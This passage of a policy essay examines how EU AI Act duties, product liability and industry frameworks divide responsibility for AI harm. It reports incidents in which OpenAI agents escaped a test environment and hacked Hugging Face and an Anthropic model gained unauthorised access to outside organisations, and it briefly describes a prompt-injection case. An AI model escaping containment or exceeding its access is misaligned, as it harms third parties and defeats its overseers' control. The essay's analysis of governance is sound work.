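Deployers have lighter duties. The main one, listed first in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 26*, is to use the system according to the provider's instructions. Deployers must also assign competent people to oversee the system, watch how it performs, and suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a risk. The European Commission's *Article 26* explains that employers must tell staff before using such a system at work, and that public authorities must register their use. These duties suit what hospital staff can know. A ward manager can notice that the night shift has stopped questioning the assistant's rankings, but can't be expected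 to find a fault in its weights.

### One third of the original's compute

A fine-tuner may also become the provider of a new general-purpose model, with its own duties under Article 53. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, this happens if the fine-tuner's training uses more than one third of the compute, measured in arithmetic operations, that was used to train the original model.

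A common estimate of training compute is:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Running the model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the sums are:

| Step | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
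| One third of that, the threshold | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| The software firm's fine-tuning | 100 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ |

The fine-tuning uses one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. If each triage record is 500 tokens long, 100 million tokens is 200,000 records, which is a large collection for a small firm. The firm would need ten billion records to reach the threshold.

If a firm cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, the guidelines set a fallback threshold, which for a model without systemic risk is one third of 10²³ operations. The Commission treats a language model as general-purpose above 10²³ operations. The example is also far below the fallback threshold, at about one eight-hundredth of it.

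The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission did not want every modification to count as a new model, because thousands of small firms would then take on duties meant for laboratories. The Commission chose a compute threshold because compute is a single number that a firm can estimate before it starts training. A list of capabilities that turn a modified model into a new one would be hard to write and harder to apply. The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, and it expected few modifications to cross the threshold at first. A firm that crosses it has to document only its own changes.

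Those are good reasons for a simple test, but compute is a poor measure of whether a change is dangerous. Training on 8,000 medical conversations weakened one model's refusals, and training a model as large as the one in the example on that little data would use far less compute than the threshold.

Marshall's change boards sorted proposed changes by whose work they might affect, however small they were. The crossed wires on Apollo 6 would have counted as trivial if measured by effort.

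The low number of firms above the threshold matters less for triage, because the software firm is the provider of a high-risk system however much compute it uses. Once the high-risk rules apply, it will have to show that the finished assistant meets them. The Act leaves a wider gap for fine-tuned models outside the high-risk list. Someone who trains a downloaded model on a small set of unpleasant conversations and publishes the result usually does not become the provider of a new model or of a high-risk system. The laboratory's duties cover the original model, so nobody has a clear duty under the Act to repeat the safety tests on the fine-tuned version.

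### What applies in December 2026

The Omnibus left the duties of model providers in place and moved the dates for high-risk systems.

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Duties of model providers (Articles 53 and 55) | 2 August 2025, but 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| AI Office's powers over model providers | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, with Articles 25 and 26 | 2 December 2027 |
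| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that were already on the market | 2 August 2030 |

Lawmakers said they delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were behind schedule. Requiring firms to meet unfinished standards would have been unfair, but the delay leaves patients without the rules' protection.

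Under a further concession, shown in the last row of the table, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply to it is exempt from most of them unless its design changes significantly. Later copies of the same system are also exempt. A firm that sells its first triage assistant in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to private hospitals for years. The exemption might discourage careless changes, but it could also discourage a firm from replacing a base model with known faults.

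The AI Office can already demand information from a provider, evaluate its model and require it to reduce a risk. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But a recall could not retrieve weights that people had already downloaded.

An implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August sets out how providers must give the AI Office access to a model and how proceedings can lead to a fine (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). Two weeks later, the Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

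The first known cases concern laboratories' own testing. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, escaped from its test environment and hacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. By early December, there appears to have been no fine or formal proceeding that could lead to one.

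Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the two OpenAI models involved was the company's flagship, Sol, and the exemption would be harder to claim for a model that customers were already using. If the exemption does apply, the Office could supervise a finished product but not the experiment in which the model first did damage. Marshall, by contrast, did most of its useful work before anything was finished, such as correcting Douglas's welding.

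### The hospital under the Act

Suppose the man with chest pain dies in December 2026 after the assistant puts him at the back of the queue. The laboratory should already have given the software firm the information listed in Annex XII, unless it is exempt because of its open-source licence or the transition period for older models. The software firm and the hospital have no high-risk duties yet, though medical-device law may already apply to the firm. The family's claim for compensation depends on liability law, which is separate from the Act.

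If the same thing happens in 2029, with an assistant first sold in 2028, the parties have more to do:

1. Before selling the assistant, the software firm must test it and complete the conformity assessment. If the assistant counts as a medical device that needs outside inspection, an inspection body takes part. If it is high-risk only because it appears in Annex III, the firm assesses its own work.

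2. The hospital must follow the firm's instructions and have trained staff oversee the rankings. A public hospital must also assess beforehand how the assistant could affect patients' fundamental rights.

3. After the death, the hospital must tell the software firm promptly and stop using the assistant if it still seems dangerous.

4. The firm must investigate, report the incident to a national authority and correct the fault.

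5. The laboratory must give the help that its written agreement with the firm provides for. If the fault lies in the base model, much depends on how well somebody drafted that agreement years earlier.

This sequence is reasonable and gives the family one company that clearly had to make the assistant safe. Step 5 is the weak point, because the firm may need to know whether the laboratory changed the model the week before and whether other customers have reported the same fault. Under the Act, the laboratory does not automatically receive the firm's incident report, and the firm does not automatically learn what the laboratory knows.

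Roles can also change unintentionally. If the hospital sells the assistant to its neighbours under its own name, it becomes the provider. It probably also becomes the provider if its staff fine-tune the assistant in a way that the original assessment did not account for and that affects whether the product meets the rules. The hospital could most easily become a provider by accident if a head nurse told colleagues to paste patients' notes into a general chatbot and ask which patient should be seen first. The hospital would then have given the chatbot a high-risk purpose and could have taken on all the provider's duties. If the chatbot's terms of use forbid high-risk purposes, its maker does not have to help the hospital meet those duties.

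If the laboratory updates its hosted base model, the update could substantially modify the triage assistant. A lawyer might then argue that the laboratory, as the third party that made the modification, has become the assistant's provider. The laboratory would reply that it changed only its own model. The Act's wording allows both arguments, so the firm and the laboratory would do better to settle in their contract who tests an update and who can delay it.

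### The AI Office compared with Marshall

The AI Office is the only public body in the EU that supervises the base model, so it is the obvious candidate for Marshall's role, but it is much smaller. Marshall had 7,740 employees at its peak. The Office has 140, of whom 40 work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. Cen and colleagues began their map of the supply chain with 36 model providers. If the Office supervised only those providers, it would have one evaluator for each.

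The comparison is a little unfair because Marshall also designed and tested rockets, while the Office builds nothing. But that work made Marshall's inspectors better. Pour Demain, a policy organisation, also thought the Office's planned staffing was inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Omnibus instructs the Commission to give the Office adequate resources but leaves the amount to the ordinary budget process.

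The Office can draw on outside experts. In June the Commission appointed a panel of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), which held a special meeting in October on models that had escaped control. Virkkunen said the EU also plans to expand its capacity to evaluate models, especially for cybersecurity, by 2027 (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). Outside experts can judge a difficult report, but they serve part-time and don't see a laboratory's daily work.

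The Office has quite strong legal powers of access. It can require a laboratory to open a model for evaluation. For certain AI systems, the Omnibus also lets its officials enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. However, many of the leading laboratories do most of their work outside the EU, and none has a resident EU official who reports to Brussels every day. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese news service Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. A resident official like Marshall's resident managers might have reported the attack to Brussels the same day.

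Marshall and the rest of NASA could also refuse to launch, but a laboratory does not need the Office's approval before it releases a model. The Office can restrict or withdraw the model later, which is a threat to a company with millions of European customers, but by then hospitals may depend on it. The Omnibus makes the Office responsible for checking a narrow group of high-risk systems before sale, and inspection bodies would do the checks. Medical devices are outside that group.

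The biggest difference is in knowledge of particular products. The Office supervises general-purpose models. It also supervises a system if the system and the model inside it come from the same company or corporate group. In the hospital's case, the laboratory and the software firm are separate companies, so the Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the triage assistant. Their responsibilities are therefore divided at the point where fine-tuning causes trouble. Even if the laboratory sold its own triage assistant, the exception for medical devices would probably leave the national authority in charge of it.

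The national authority can ask the Office to investigate a system that the Office supervises, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. For a triage assistant from a separate firm, the authority and the Office would have to cooperate across their separate responsibilities. Some countries have barely begun to prepare. The deadline for telling the Commission which body would serve as their point of contact was August 2025, but by March 2026 only eight countries had reportedly done so.

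A software firm can now complain directly to the AI Office if it believes a laboratory has failed to meet its duties on documentation, copyright or security, which gives small firms some help against their suppliers. With enough complaints, the Office could notice that several firms have the same trouble with one model, a pattern no single firm could see. Rudolph's managers for the whole rocket had a similar advantage over the people in charge of one stage.

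The Office is still not an integrator. It can punish a laboratory for giving poor information, but it has no duty to make the triage assistant work and loses nothing if the hospital goes back to paper. Marshall needed the rocket to fly, and a health service that buys triage assistants has a similar interest in the result. The Office's documents and evaluations would be more useful to such a buyer than to a regulator that sees only the model.

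### Arguments over the division

Before the Act was final, Philipp Hacker and two colleagues argued in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023) for dividing duties by role, with basic standards for all large models, stricter duties for high-risk uses, and cooperation along the supply chain. The Act broadly follows that pattern. They reasoned that a laboratory cannot manage the risks of every possible use of its model, while a firm that builds a triage product at least knows that it is for triage. Maria Basso of the World Economic Forum similarly said that a single line of responsibility is unrealistic and that several parties have to share it.

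Lilian Edwards, a law professor, argued in *Regulating AI in Europe* (2022) that the draft Act treated AI much like an ordinary product that leaves the factory finished, whereas an AI system passes through many hands and keeps changing. The final Act partly met this criticism by adding duties for model providers, and the Omnibus has since added a duty to disclose failure modes. But responsibility for a high-risk system still rests mainly with one provider, which may be unable to inspect or repair the system's most important component.

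Under Reed and colleagues' test, a responsible party should both know a risk and be able to control it. The hospital's duties meet this test fairly well. The software firm knows its own training data and can test the finished assistant, so it makes sense for it to answer for those, but it fails the test for hidden changes in a hosted model. Moving all responsibility back to the laboratory would be no better, since the laboratory may never have seen a triage record. Requiring the laboratory to give notice of changes and share relevant test results would be a small burden and would fix more of the problem than lowering the compute threshold.

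AI agents make the division harder to apply. In *Ahead of the Curve* (2025), Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet of The Future Society, a policy institute, concluded that the Act can cover agents, though lawmakers did not write it with agents in mind. An agent that runs on a general-purpose model has a model provider, a system provider and usually a deployer, so the Act's ordinary roles exist.

These duties are harder to apply when the agent acts on its own initiative. Suppose the triage assistant can use other software, and it finds an online translation service for a patient who speaks no English. The service mistranslates "pressure in my chest". A high-risk provider is supposed to have a written agreement with the supplier of each service it uses, but nobody at the software firm knew that the assistant would choose this one. The firm could limit the assistant to approved services, which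 is probably the safest answer for a hospital, but the assistant would lose some of the flexibility that makes agents attractive. The Omnibus lists agentic AI among the technologies that inspection bodies may seek approval to assess, but it has no rule on who is responsible for a service that an agent chooses itself.

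## Courts and product liability: sharing the cost after harm

If the family of the man with chest pain seeks compensation, liability law decides who must pay them. Liability law can work without an integrator because a court can divide the loss among the firms according to what each contributed. In practice, the family can collect only from firms that are within the court's jurisdiction and still have money.

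### When a component maker pays

In the US and Europe, a manufacturer is generally liable for harm caused by a defect in its product even if it was careful, a rule called strict liability. Under this rule, a carmaker is still liable for harm caused by faulty brakes that it bought from another company.

The maker of a part is liable in fewer situations. In an order of May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out two of them under that state's law:

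1. The component was itself defective and caused the harm.

2. The component's maker took a substantial part in integrating it into the finished product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

If Apollo 13's crew had died and their families had sued the maker of the oxygen tank's switches, the maker would probably have owed nothing under Florida's rule, because the switches met its customer's specification. Beech and North American would have found it harder to defend themselves, because they had put a sound switch into a system that didn't suit it.

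A laboratory could be liable if its base model misread "no chest pain" before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning caused the fault, the family would have to show that the laboratory had taken a substantial part in adapting the model.

The order cites two older cases that limit this. In one, a company had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn, and the court held that this alone was not substantial participation. In the other, makers of generic drugs had copied the labels of brand-name drugs, and the court held that this did not make the brand-name companies suppliers of a component. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that only publishes a research paper has not supplied a component, but one that hands over a model's weights probably has.

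Deployers can be liable too. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a Canadian case from 2024 in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost. In the same year a court in California allowed a claim that Workday, which sells AI tools for screening job applicants, had acted as the employers' agent. That could let rejected applicants sue the supplier as well as the employer. The ruling only let the claim go forward, although Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, describes it as a finding of liability.

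### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The Florida order came from the first prominent lawsuit to test these rules on a chatbot. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. For months he had been using Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters, and he had become deeply attached to one of them. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google.

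The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Judge Anne Conway's order decided which claims could proceed, not whether anyone was liable.

The defendants argued that the app was a service, to which strict product liability does not apply, and that the US Constitution protected its output as speech. Courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products, so Conway separated the app's design from the content of its conversations. Garcia complained, among other things, that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and imitated human mannerisms. Conway treated the app as a product for these complaints because they concerned its design. Conway also said she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech.

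The distinction was easier to apply in an earlier Florida case, in which a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed the company's app for distracting the driver. A wrong triage ranking is itself information, so the family would do better to challenge a design choice behind it, such as the software firm's failure to test how the assistant handled negations.

The claims against Google matter more for a chain of suppliers. Character.AI's founders had developed a language model called LaMDA at Google, which refused to release it to the public, citing its safety policies. They left in November 2021 to start Character.AI. Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI was first built at Google, and that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology. From May 2023, Google also supplied the computing power to run the app.

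Conway held that Google would not be a component supplier merely because Character Technologies used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. But Garcia had alleged more, and Conway found that Google's supply of computing supported the claim of substantial participation. Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly helped Character Technologies do wrong. That claim requires actual knowledge, and Google's employees had studied the dangers of its models. It also requires substantial help, and Google allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies.

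According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress failed. Google strongly disagreed with the ruling and said it had not created, designed or managed Character.AI's app "or any component part of it".

In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so no court decided whether Google had supplied a component or whether the app's design had caused the death. The parties did not disclose the terms of the settlement.

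The ruling binds no other court, but it gives laboratories an incentive to avoid learning about their customers' products. A laboratory that hosts a customer's fine-tuning, studies its product and helps to fix it is taking a larger part in the integration. If it finds a danger and carries on, it also has the knowledge that the second claim requires. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise it to sell access to the model and ask no questions, whereas Marshall's engineers improved Douglas's stage by studying it and helping to fix it. Courts could reduce the problem by also treating a laboratory's failure to look for dangers as a fault.

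### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites both high costs and possible liabilities from lawsuits. The families' claims were therefore one of several pressures, and the filing does not show that they alone would have bankrupted the company.

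The company had realised much of its value two years earlier. In August 2024 it announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed its model and rehired the founders and several key employees. Garcia alleged that this left "a shell of a company". In December 2026 the company chose buyers for what remained. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the winning bid for the app, brand and models at just over $32 million. Disney is to pay another $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims it held. Together, the two bids come to about 2 percent of the Google deal.

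In early December, the sale was still awaiting a court hearing, and state regulators opposed it. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the sale covers 21 million user accounts and that only $24.7 million of the main bid is cash.

A bankruptcy of this kind usually pauses lawsuits against the company. Lenders with security over its assets are paid first, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy itself. Injured people normally share what is left with the other ordinary creditors. If $20 million remained to meet $200 million of such claims, a person with a $1 million claim would receive $100,000. Insurance may add to this. A buyer can usually take over the assets free of the old company's debts, so a new owner can keep running an app without owing anything to the people it has already harmed.

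An injured person therefore has a strong reason to sue a richer company further up the supply chain. Suing that company is fair if it contributed to the harm, but its wealth is not evidence that it did.

### People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 over an attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face that summer. The case concerns OpenAI's own experiments, so there is no fine-tuner or deployer to share the blame.

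The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed safeguards while testing them, missed signs that its agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint puts the number of agents at about 700. It adds that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, after publicly disclosing only 27.

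California makes two legal claims against OpenAI. The first is that the company broke the state's law against unfair business practices, partly by misleading people about its precautions. The second is that its conduct is a public nuisance, a threat to rights that the public shares. An OpenAI spokesman told Boone that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that the company had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). As of early December, the case has only just begun and no court has tested the allegations.

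Bonta wants a court to order safer practices and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations. These orders probably matter more than the penalties he seeks, which are $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000, though they could be much larger if it also counted misleading statements.

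The suit has an advantage over a family's claim because the state does not have to wait for an injury and then show which part of the product caused it. The suit also avoids the dispute over whether the AI Act covers testing before release. But penalties go to public funds, so Hugging Face would need its own claim to recover its losses.

Florida has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harm to ChatGPT users. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports ten claims in the suit.

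### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU has rewritten its product liability rules with software in mind. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules it replaces continue to cover older ones. Each member state must implement the Directive in its own law by that date. If a state is late, a patient there cannot normally enforce the Directive against a private company, but the courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

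Software now counts as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The main roles for the triage assistant are as follows.

| Party | Position under the Directive |
|---|---|
| Software firm | Liable as manufacturer if the assistant is defective, even if the base model caused the defect |
| Laboratory | Liable as a component maker if its model was defective and made the assistant defective |
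| Hospital | Not liable merely for using the assistant, though national negligence law may apply |

The injured person must prove that a defect caused them damage, but not that anybody was careless. The damage can include medically recognised psychological harm. A company cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the victim.

The laboratory has a defence if the fault lies in the design of the finished product, so it would argue that the base model was sound and fine-tuning introduced the fault. The software firm would reply that the base model already had the weakness, and might test an unmodified copy to show it. If the laboratory hosted the model and has since replaced it, there may be no copy to test.

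Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplied it outside any commercial activity. A firm that builds such software into a product is still liable for the software's defects. It is less clear whether the exemption would cover a large company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers for its other services.

A hospital can count as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the assistant outside the software firm's control and then puts it into service. Where product safety law sets a threshold for substantial modification, that threshold applies. Otherwise, a change is substantial if it makes the product more hazardous and alters its performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee. This test suits fine-tuning better than the AI Act's compute threshold because it is based on the effect of the change. The hospital is not liable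 if the defect lies in a part its modification did not affect, but that is hard to show when fine-tuning may have changed every weight.

Manufacturers could once defend themselves by arguing that a product was safe when it left the factory. They now remain liable for defects that arise from software updates within their control, or from a failure to supply updates needed for safety. That control includes third-party updates they have authorised, so the software firm may have to answer for a change to the hosted model that it agreed to in general terms but never saw. *Law at the Speed of AI* adds that a product's ability to keep learning after release is a factor in judging whether it is defective.

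The Directive also helps claimants who don't know how the product works internally. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product didn't comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Patients can't yet rely on a breach of the AI Act's high-risk rules, which lawmakers have postponed, but they can rely on a breach of medical-device law. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

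Companies liable under the Directive for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so the injured person can recover the whole loss from any one of them. That company can then claim contributions from the others under national law. A company's liability also stays the same if someone the Directive does not cover, such as a careless hospital, contributed to the harm.

A small company that supplies software as a component has some protection, because it can agree with the manufacturer that the manufacturer will not try to recover compensation from it. In the AI chain, however, the small company usually assembles the product and a much larger one supplies the component, so the rule would seldom help the firms that most need it.

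### Dividing €1 million

Suppose the hospital is a private clinic that has gone bankrupt, and a court values the family's loss at €1 million. The court finds the laboratory 20 percent at fault, the fine-tuner 30 percent and the clinic 50 percent. Suppose also that the base model was defective, since otherwise the laboratory would owe nothing under the Directive.

Under separate liability, each party owes only its own share. The laboratory pays €200,000 and the fine-tuner pays €300,000, but the family does not receive the clinic's €500,000.

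Under joint and several liability, the family can demand the full €1 million from the laboratory. The laboratory then recovers €300,000 from the fine-tuner and nothing from the clinic, so it bears €700,000, three and a half times its share.

Some legal systems, including Germany's, divide the share that one party cannot pay among the parties that still can. The laboratory and the fine-tuner would split the clinic's €500,000 in the ratio of 20 to 30, so the laboratory would pay an extra €200,000 and the fine-tuner an extra €300,000.

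| Who bears the loss | Separate | Joint and several | Joint and several, missing share divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | €200,000 | €700,000 | €400,000 |
| Fine-tuner | €300,000 | €300,000 | €600,000 |
| Clinic | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Family | €500,000 | €0 | €0 |

If the clinic's creditors eventually received ten cents on the euro, the clinic would contribute €50,000 and the others would lose slightly less. If the small fine-tuner also went bankrupt under the third rule, the laboratory could end up paying nearly the whole bill.

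Joint and several liability seems better for the family, who chose none of these companies and could not have checked their finances. It is less clearly fair to the laboratory, which may never have heard of the clinic. But the laboratory can at least decide whom to supply, ask for proof of insurance, or seek an indemnity in its contracts.

The percentages look more exact than they are. Hilbert proposes that each party's share should reflect how far its deliberate choices shaped the harmful output and how foreseeable the harm was. He compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides, whose maker chose the odds but not the individual roll. That is a good reason to hold the laboratory responsible for the odds, but it doesn't settle how to divide the blame once a fine-tuner has changed them. A court can still choose 20 and 30 percent by judgement, much as it does after a road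 accident.

### How Apollo paid for failure

Apollo had less need to divide blame among contractors because the government paid for most of the work, including most repairs. After Apollo 13, NASA planned to pay for the changes itself, so engineers could redesign the tank without first settling Beech's share of the blame.

US law generally prevents members of the armed forces and their families from suing the government over injuries in service, and all three astronauts who died in the Apollo fire of 1967 were military officers. Betty Grissom, the widow of the mission's commander, sued North American, which settled with her in 1972 for a reported $350,000.

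NASA had supervised the spacecraft's design and accepted the result, but a supplier was easier to sue. So even in a programme with a strong integrator, responsibility for the whole did not mean legal liability to the people it harmed. The sum was only about a hundredth of the fees Boeing had at risk on the first stage.

AI has no equivalent of NASA, which paid the Saturn V's contractors. A laboratory, a fine-tuner and a deployer such as a clinic each pay for their own repairs, and each has a reason to wait until another accepts the blame.

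### Incentives, delay and pooled funds

The most direct argument for liability is that it compensates people who are harmed, but it can also prevent harm. Suppose a €50,000 test would let the laboratory find and fix a fault that otherwise has a one-in-ten chance of causing a €1 million loss. The test prevents an average loss of €100,000, so somebody should run it. If the laboratory expects to bear only 20 percent of any loss, the test saves it an average of €20,000, and it may decide not to run the test. If it expects to bear 70 percent, the average saving is €70,000, which is more than the test costs.

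The incentive is unreliable, though. In this example, it is strong enough only when the clinic can't pay. A court might also increase the laboratory's share for skipping an obvious test, but that would strengthen the incentive only if the laboratory anticipated it. A nearly bankrupt company has little reason to prevent losses it will never pay for.

Liability law is also slow. Nearly two years passed between Sewell Setzer's death and the settlement, whereas Marshall and its partners agreed on a fix for the first stage's pogo in a little over three months. The comparison is unfair to the courts, since finding a mechanical fault is a different task from settling a dispute about blame. But chatbots change so quickly that a company may have withdrawn a version by the time a court has examined it.

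The other difficulty is proving that an AI system caused the harm. Hilbert cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which he calculates to be 630,000 people. Many people would have had such symptoms anyway, so the figures do not establish that ChatGPT made anybody ill. Individual lawsuits are a poor fit for this kind of harm, because a chatbot could be making thousands of people worse and each of them might be unable to prove it. Hilbert would have courts presume a defect when an AI system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, and leave the company to show that it took adequate care. This is sensible when the company has the records, but it helps less when the dispute is over whether the system caused the harm.

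Settlements can also prevent others from learning from a case. The board that investigated Apollo 13 published its findings, so other engineers could learn about the switches. The parties in Garcia had no duty to publish what they learned. A confidential payment may be the best result for a grieving family, but other developers learn little from it about which design choices to avoid.

Pooled funds could deal with some of these problems. Hilbert describes three American models:

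- Under the Superfund law on polluted sites, firms that contributed to the pollution pay for the clean-up, and each has to prove it if it thinks it owes less.
- A tax on every dose of vaccine pays for a fund that compensates people with certain injuries. About 60 percent of its awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine was the cause.
- Nuclear operators must all contribute to shared insurance.

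The new Directive also lets member states set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for people who cannot recover their loss because the liable companies are insolvent. If 1,000 hospitals each paid €2,000 a year into a scheme, it would collect €2 million a year, enough to cover four unpaid shares of €500,000. Patients would be paid sooner, and the laboratory would not have to cover the clinic's debts.

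However, a flat charge would weaken the incentive to be careful, because a hospital with a badly tested assistant would pay the same as one with a well-tested assistant. *Law at the Speed of AI* adds that companies cannot easily insure a risk they have no means of managing. A fund could charge less to firms that test each version and report their failures, but it would then need engineers who could tell a good test from a poor one. The hospitals and most of the software firms also lack such engineers.

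## Industry frameworks and contracts between AI firms

A court can divide a loss only after it occurs, but the laboratory, the software firm and the hospital could agree beforehand who will do what. The AI industry has borrowed much of its thinking about such agreements from cloud computing.

### Shared responsibility in the cloud

A hospital that rents computing from a cloud company shares the work of keeping its systems secure. Who does what depends on what the hospital rents:

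- If it rents infrastructure, it gets machines, storage and a network. The cloud company looks after those, and the hospital looks after everything it installs on them.
- If it rents a platform, the cloud company also maintains the operating system and the programming tools. The hospital looks after its own application and data.
- If it rents a finished application, such as email, the cloud company runs nearly everything. The hospital still decides who may have an account and what they may put in it.

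Dividing responsibility works in cloud computing because the layers are fairly independent. A cloud company can replace a faulty disk without changing how a hospital's software calculates a dose. But a laboratory that replaces a base model may change the behaviour of every product built on it, so AI firms' work can be interdependent even when their duties are clearly divided.

### The Coalition for Secure AI's five layers

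The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry project under the standards body OASIS. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) extends the cloud model to AI by dividing a system into five layers.

| Layer | In the triage example |
|---|---|
| Business and usage | The hospital's policies, staff training and compliance with medical rules |
| Information | Which patient records the assistant may read, and who may use it |
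| Application | The software firm's product, including its checks on the model's answers |
| Platform | The service that runs and fine-tunes the model |
| Model | The laboratory's base model, its training data and its testing |

CoSAI also defines eight roles, including model provider, data provider, application developer and platform provider. A company can hold more than one. The central rule is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party. Rudolph similarly insisted on a person's name on every chart, but CoSAI usually accepts a company as the accountable party.

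CoSAI illustrates the rule with a prompt injection, an attack in which someone gives a model instructions that override its own. Suppose a customer-service chatbot obeys such instructions and reveals personal data. The model provider is responsible for the model's weakness to the attack and for documenting that weakness. The cloud company is responsible for stopping the damage from spreading through its infrastructure. The application developer is responsible for the checks that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation using the chatbot is responsible for deciding which data it could reach and for having a plan for when something goes wrong.

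CoSAI expects that, without such a list, the model provider will blame the configuration, the cloud company will blame its customer, and the application team will blame the model. The list is an improvement because it lets each of the four parties start its own repair without first agreeing on who was at fault.

### The triage assistant under CoSAI's rules

In tables of this kind, the accountable party answers for the result and the responsible party does the work. If the laboratory is the model provider and the software firm is the application developer, CoSAI's assignments include these:

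| Activity | Laboratory | Software firm | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training staff to use the assistant | Supports | Responsible | Accountable |
| Usage policy and administrative controls | Not involved | Responsible | Accountable |
| Safety systems in the application | Supports | Accountable | Responsible |
| Safety and security of the model | Accountable | Supports | Not involved |
| Fine-tuning | Accountable | Responsible | Supports |

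Most of this is sensible, but the last row is strange. It holds the laboratory accountable for fine-tuning that the software firm does, perhaps on weights it downloaded without the laboratory's knowledge. Under CoSAI's definitions, a firm that "significantly" modifies a model for distribution counts as a model provider itself, which would make the software firm accountable for its own fine-tuning. But CoSAI doesn't define "significantly", and its definition of an application developer covers only light customisation, such as writing prompts, so it is unclear which definition fits a firm that fine-tunes on triage records. The EU settled the same question with a compute threshold, which is a poor measure of danger but a clear rule.

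CoSAI also departs from the rule of one accountable party elsewhere. It has the application developer and the supplier of the agent software share accountability for agents that act with little supervision. One summary table lists a customer who rents bare infrastructure as fully accountable for all five layers, but marks the same layers as "provider-managed". A first version may well contain such slips, but in a dispute each company could cite the description that favored it.

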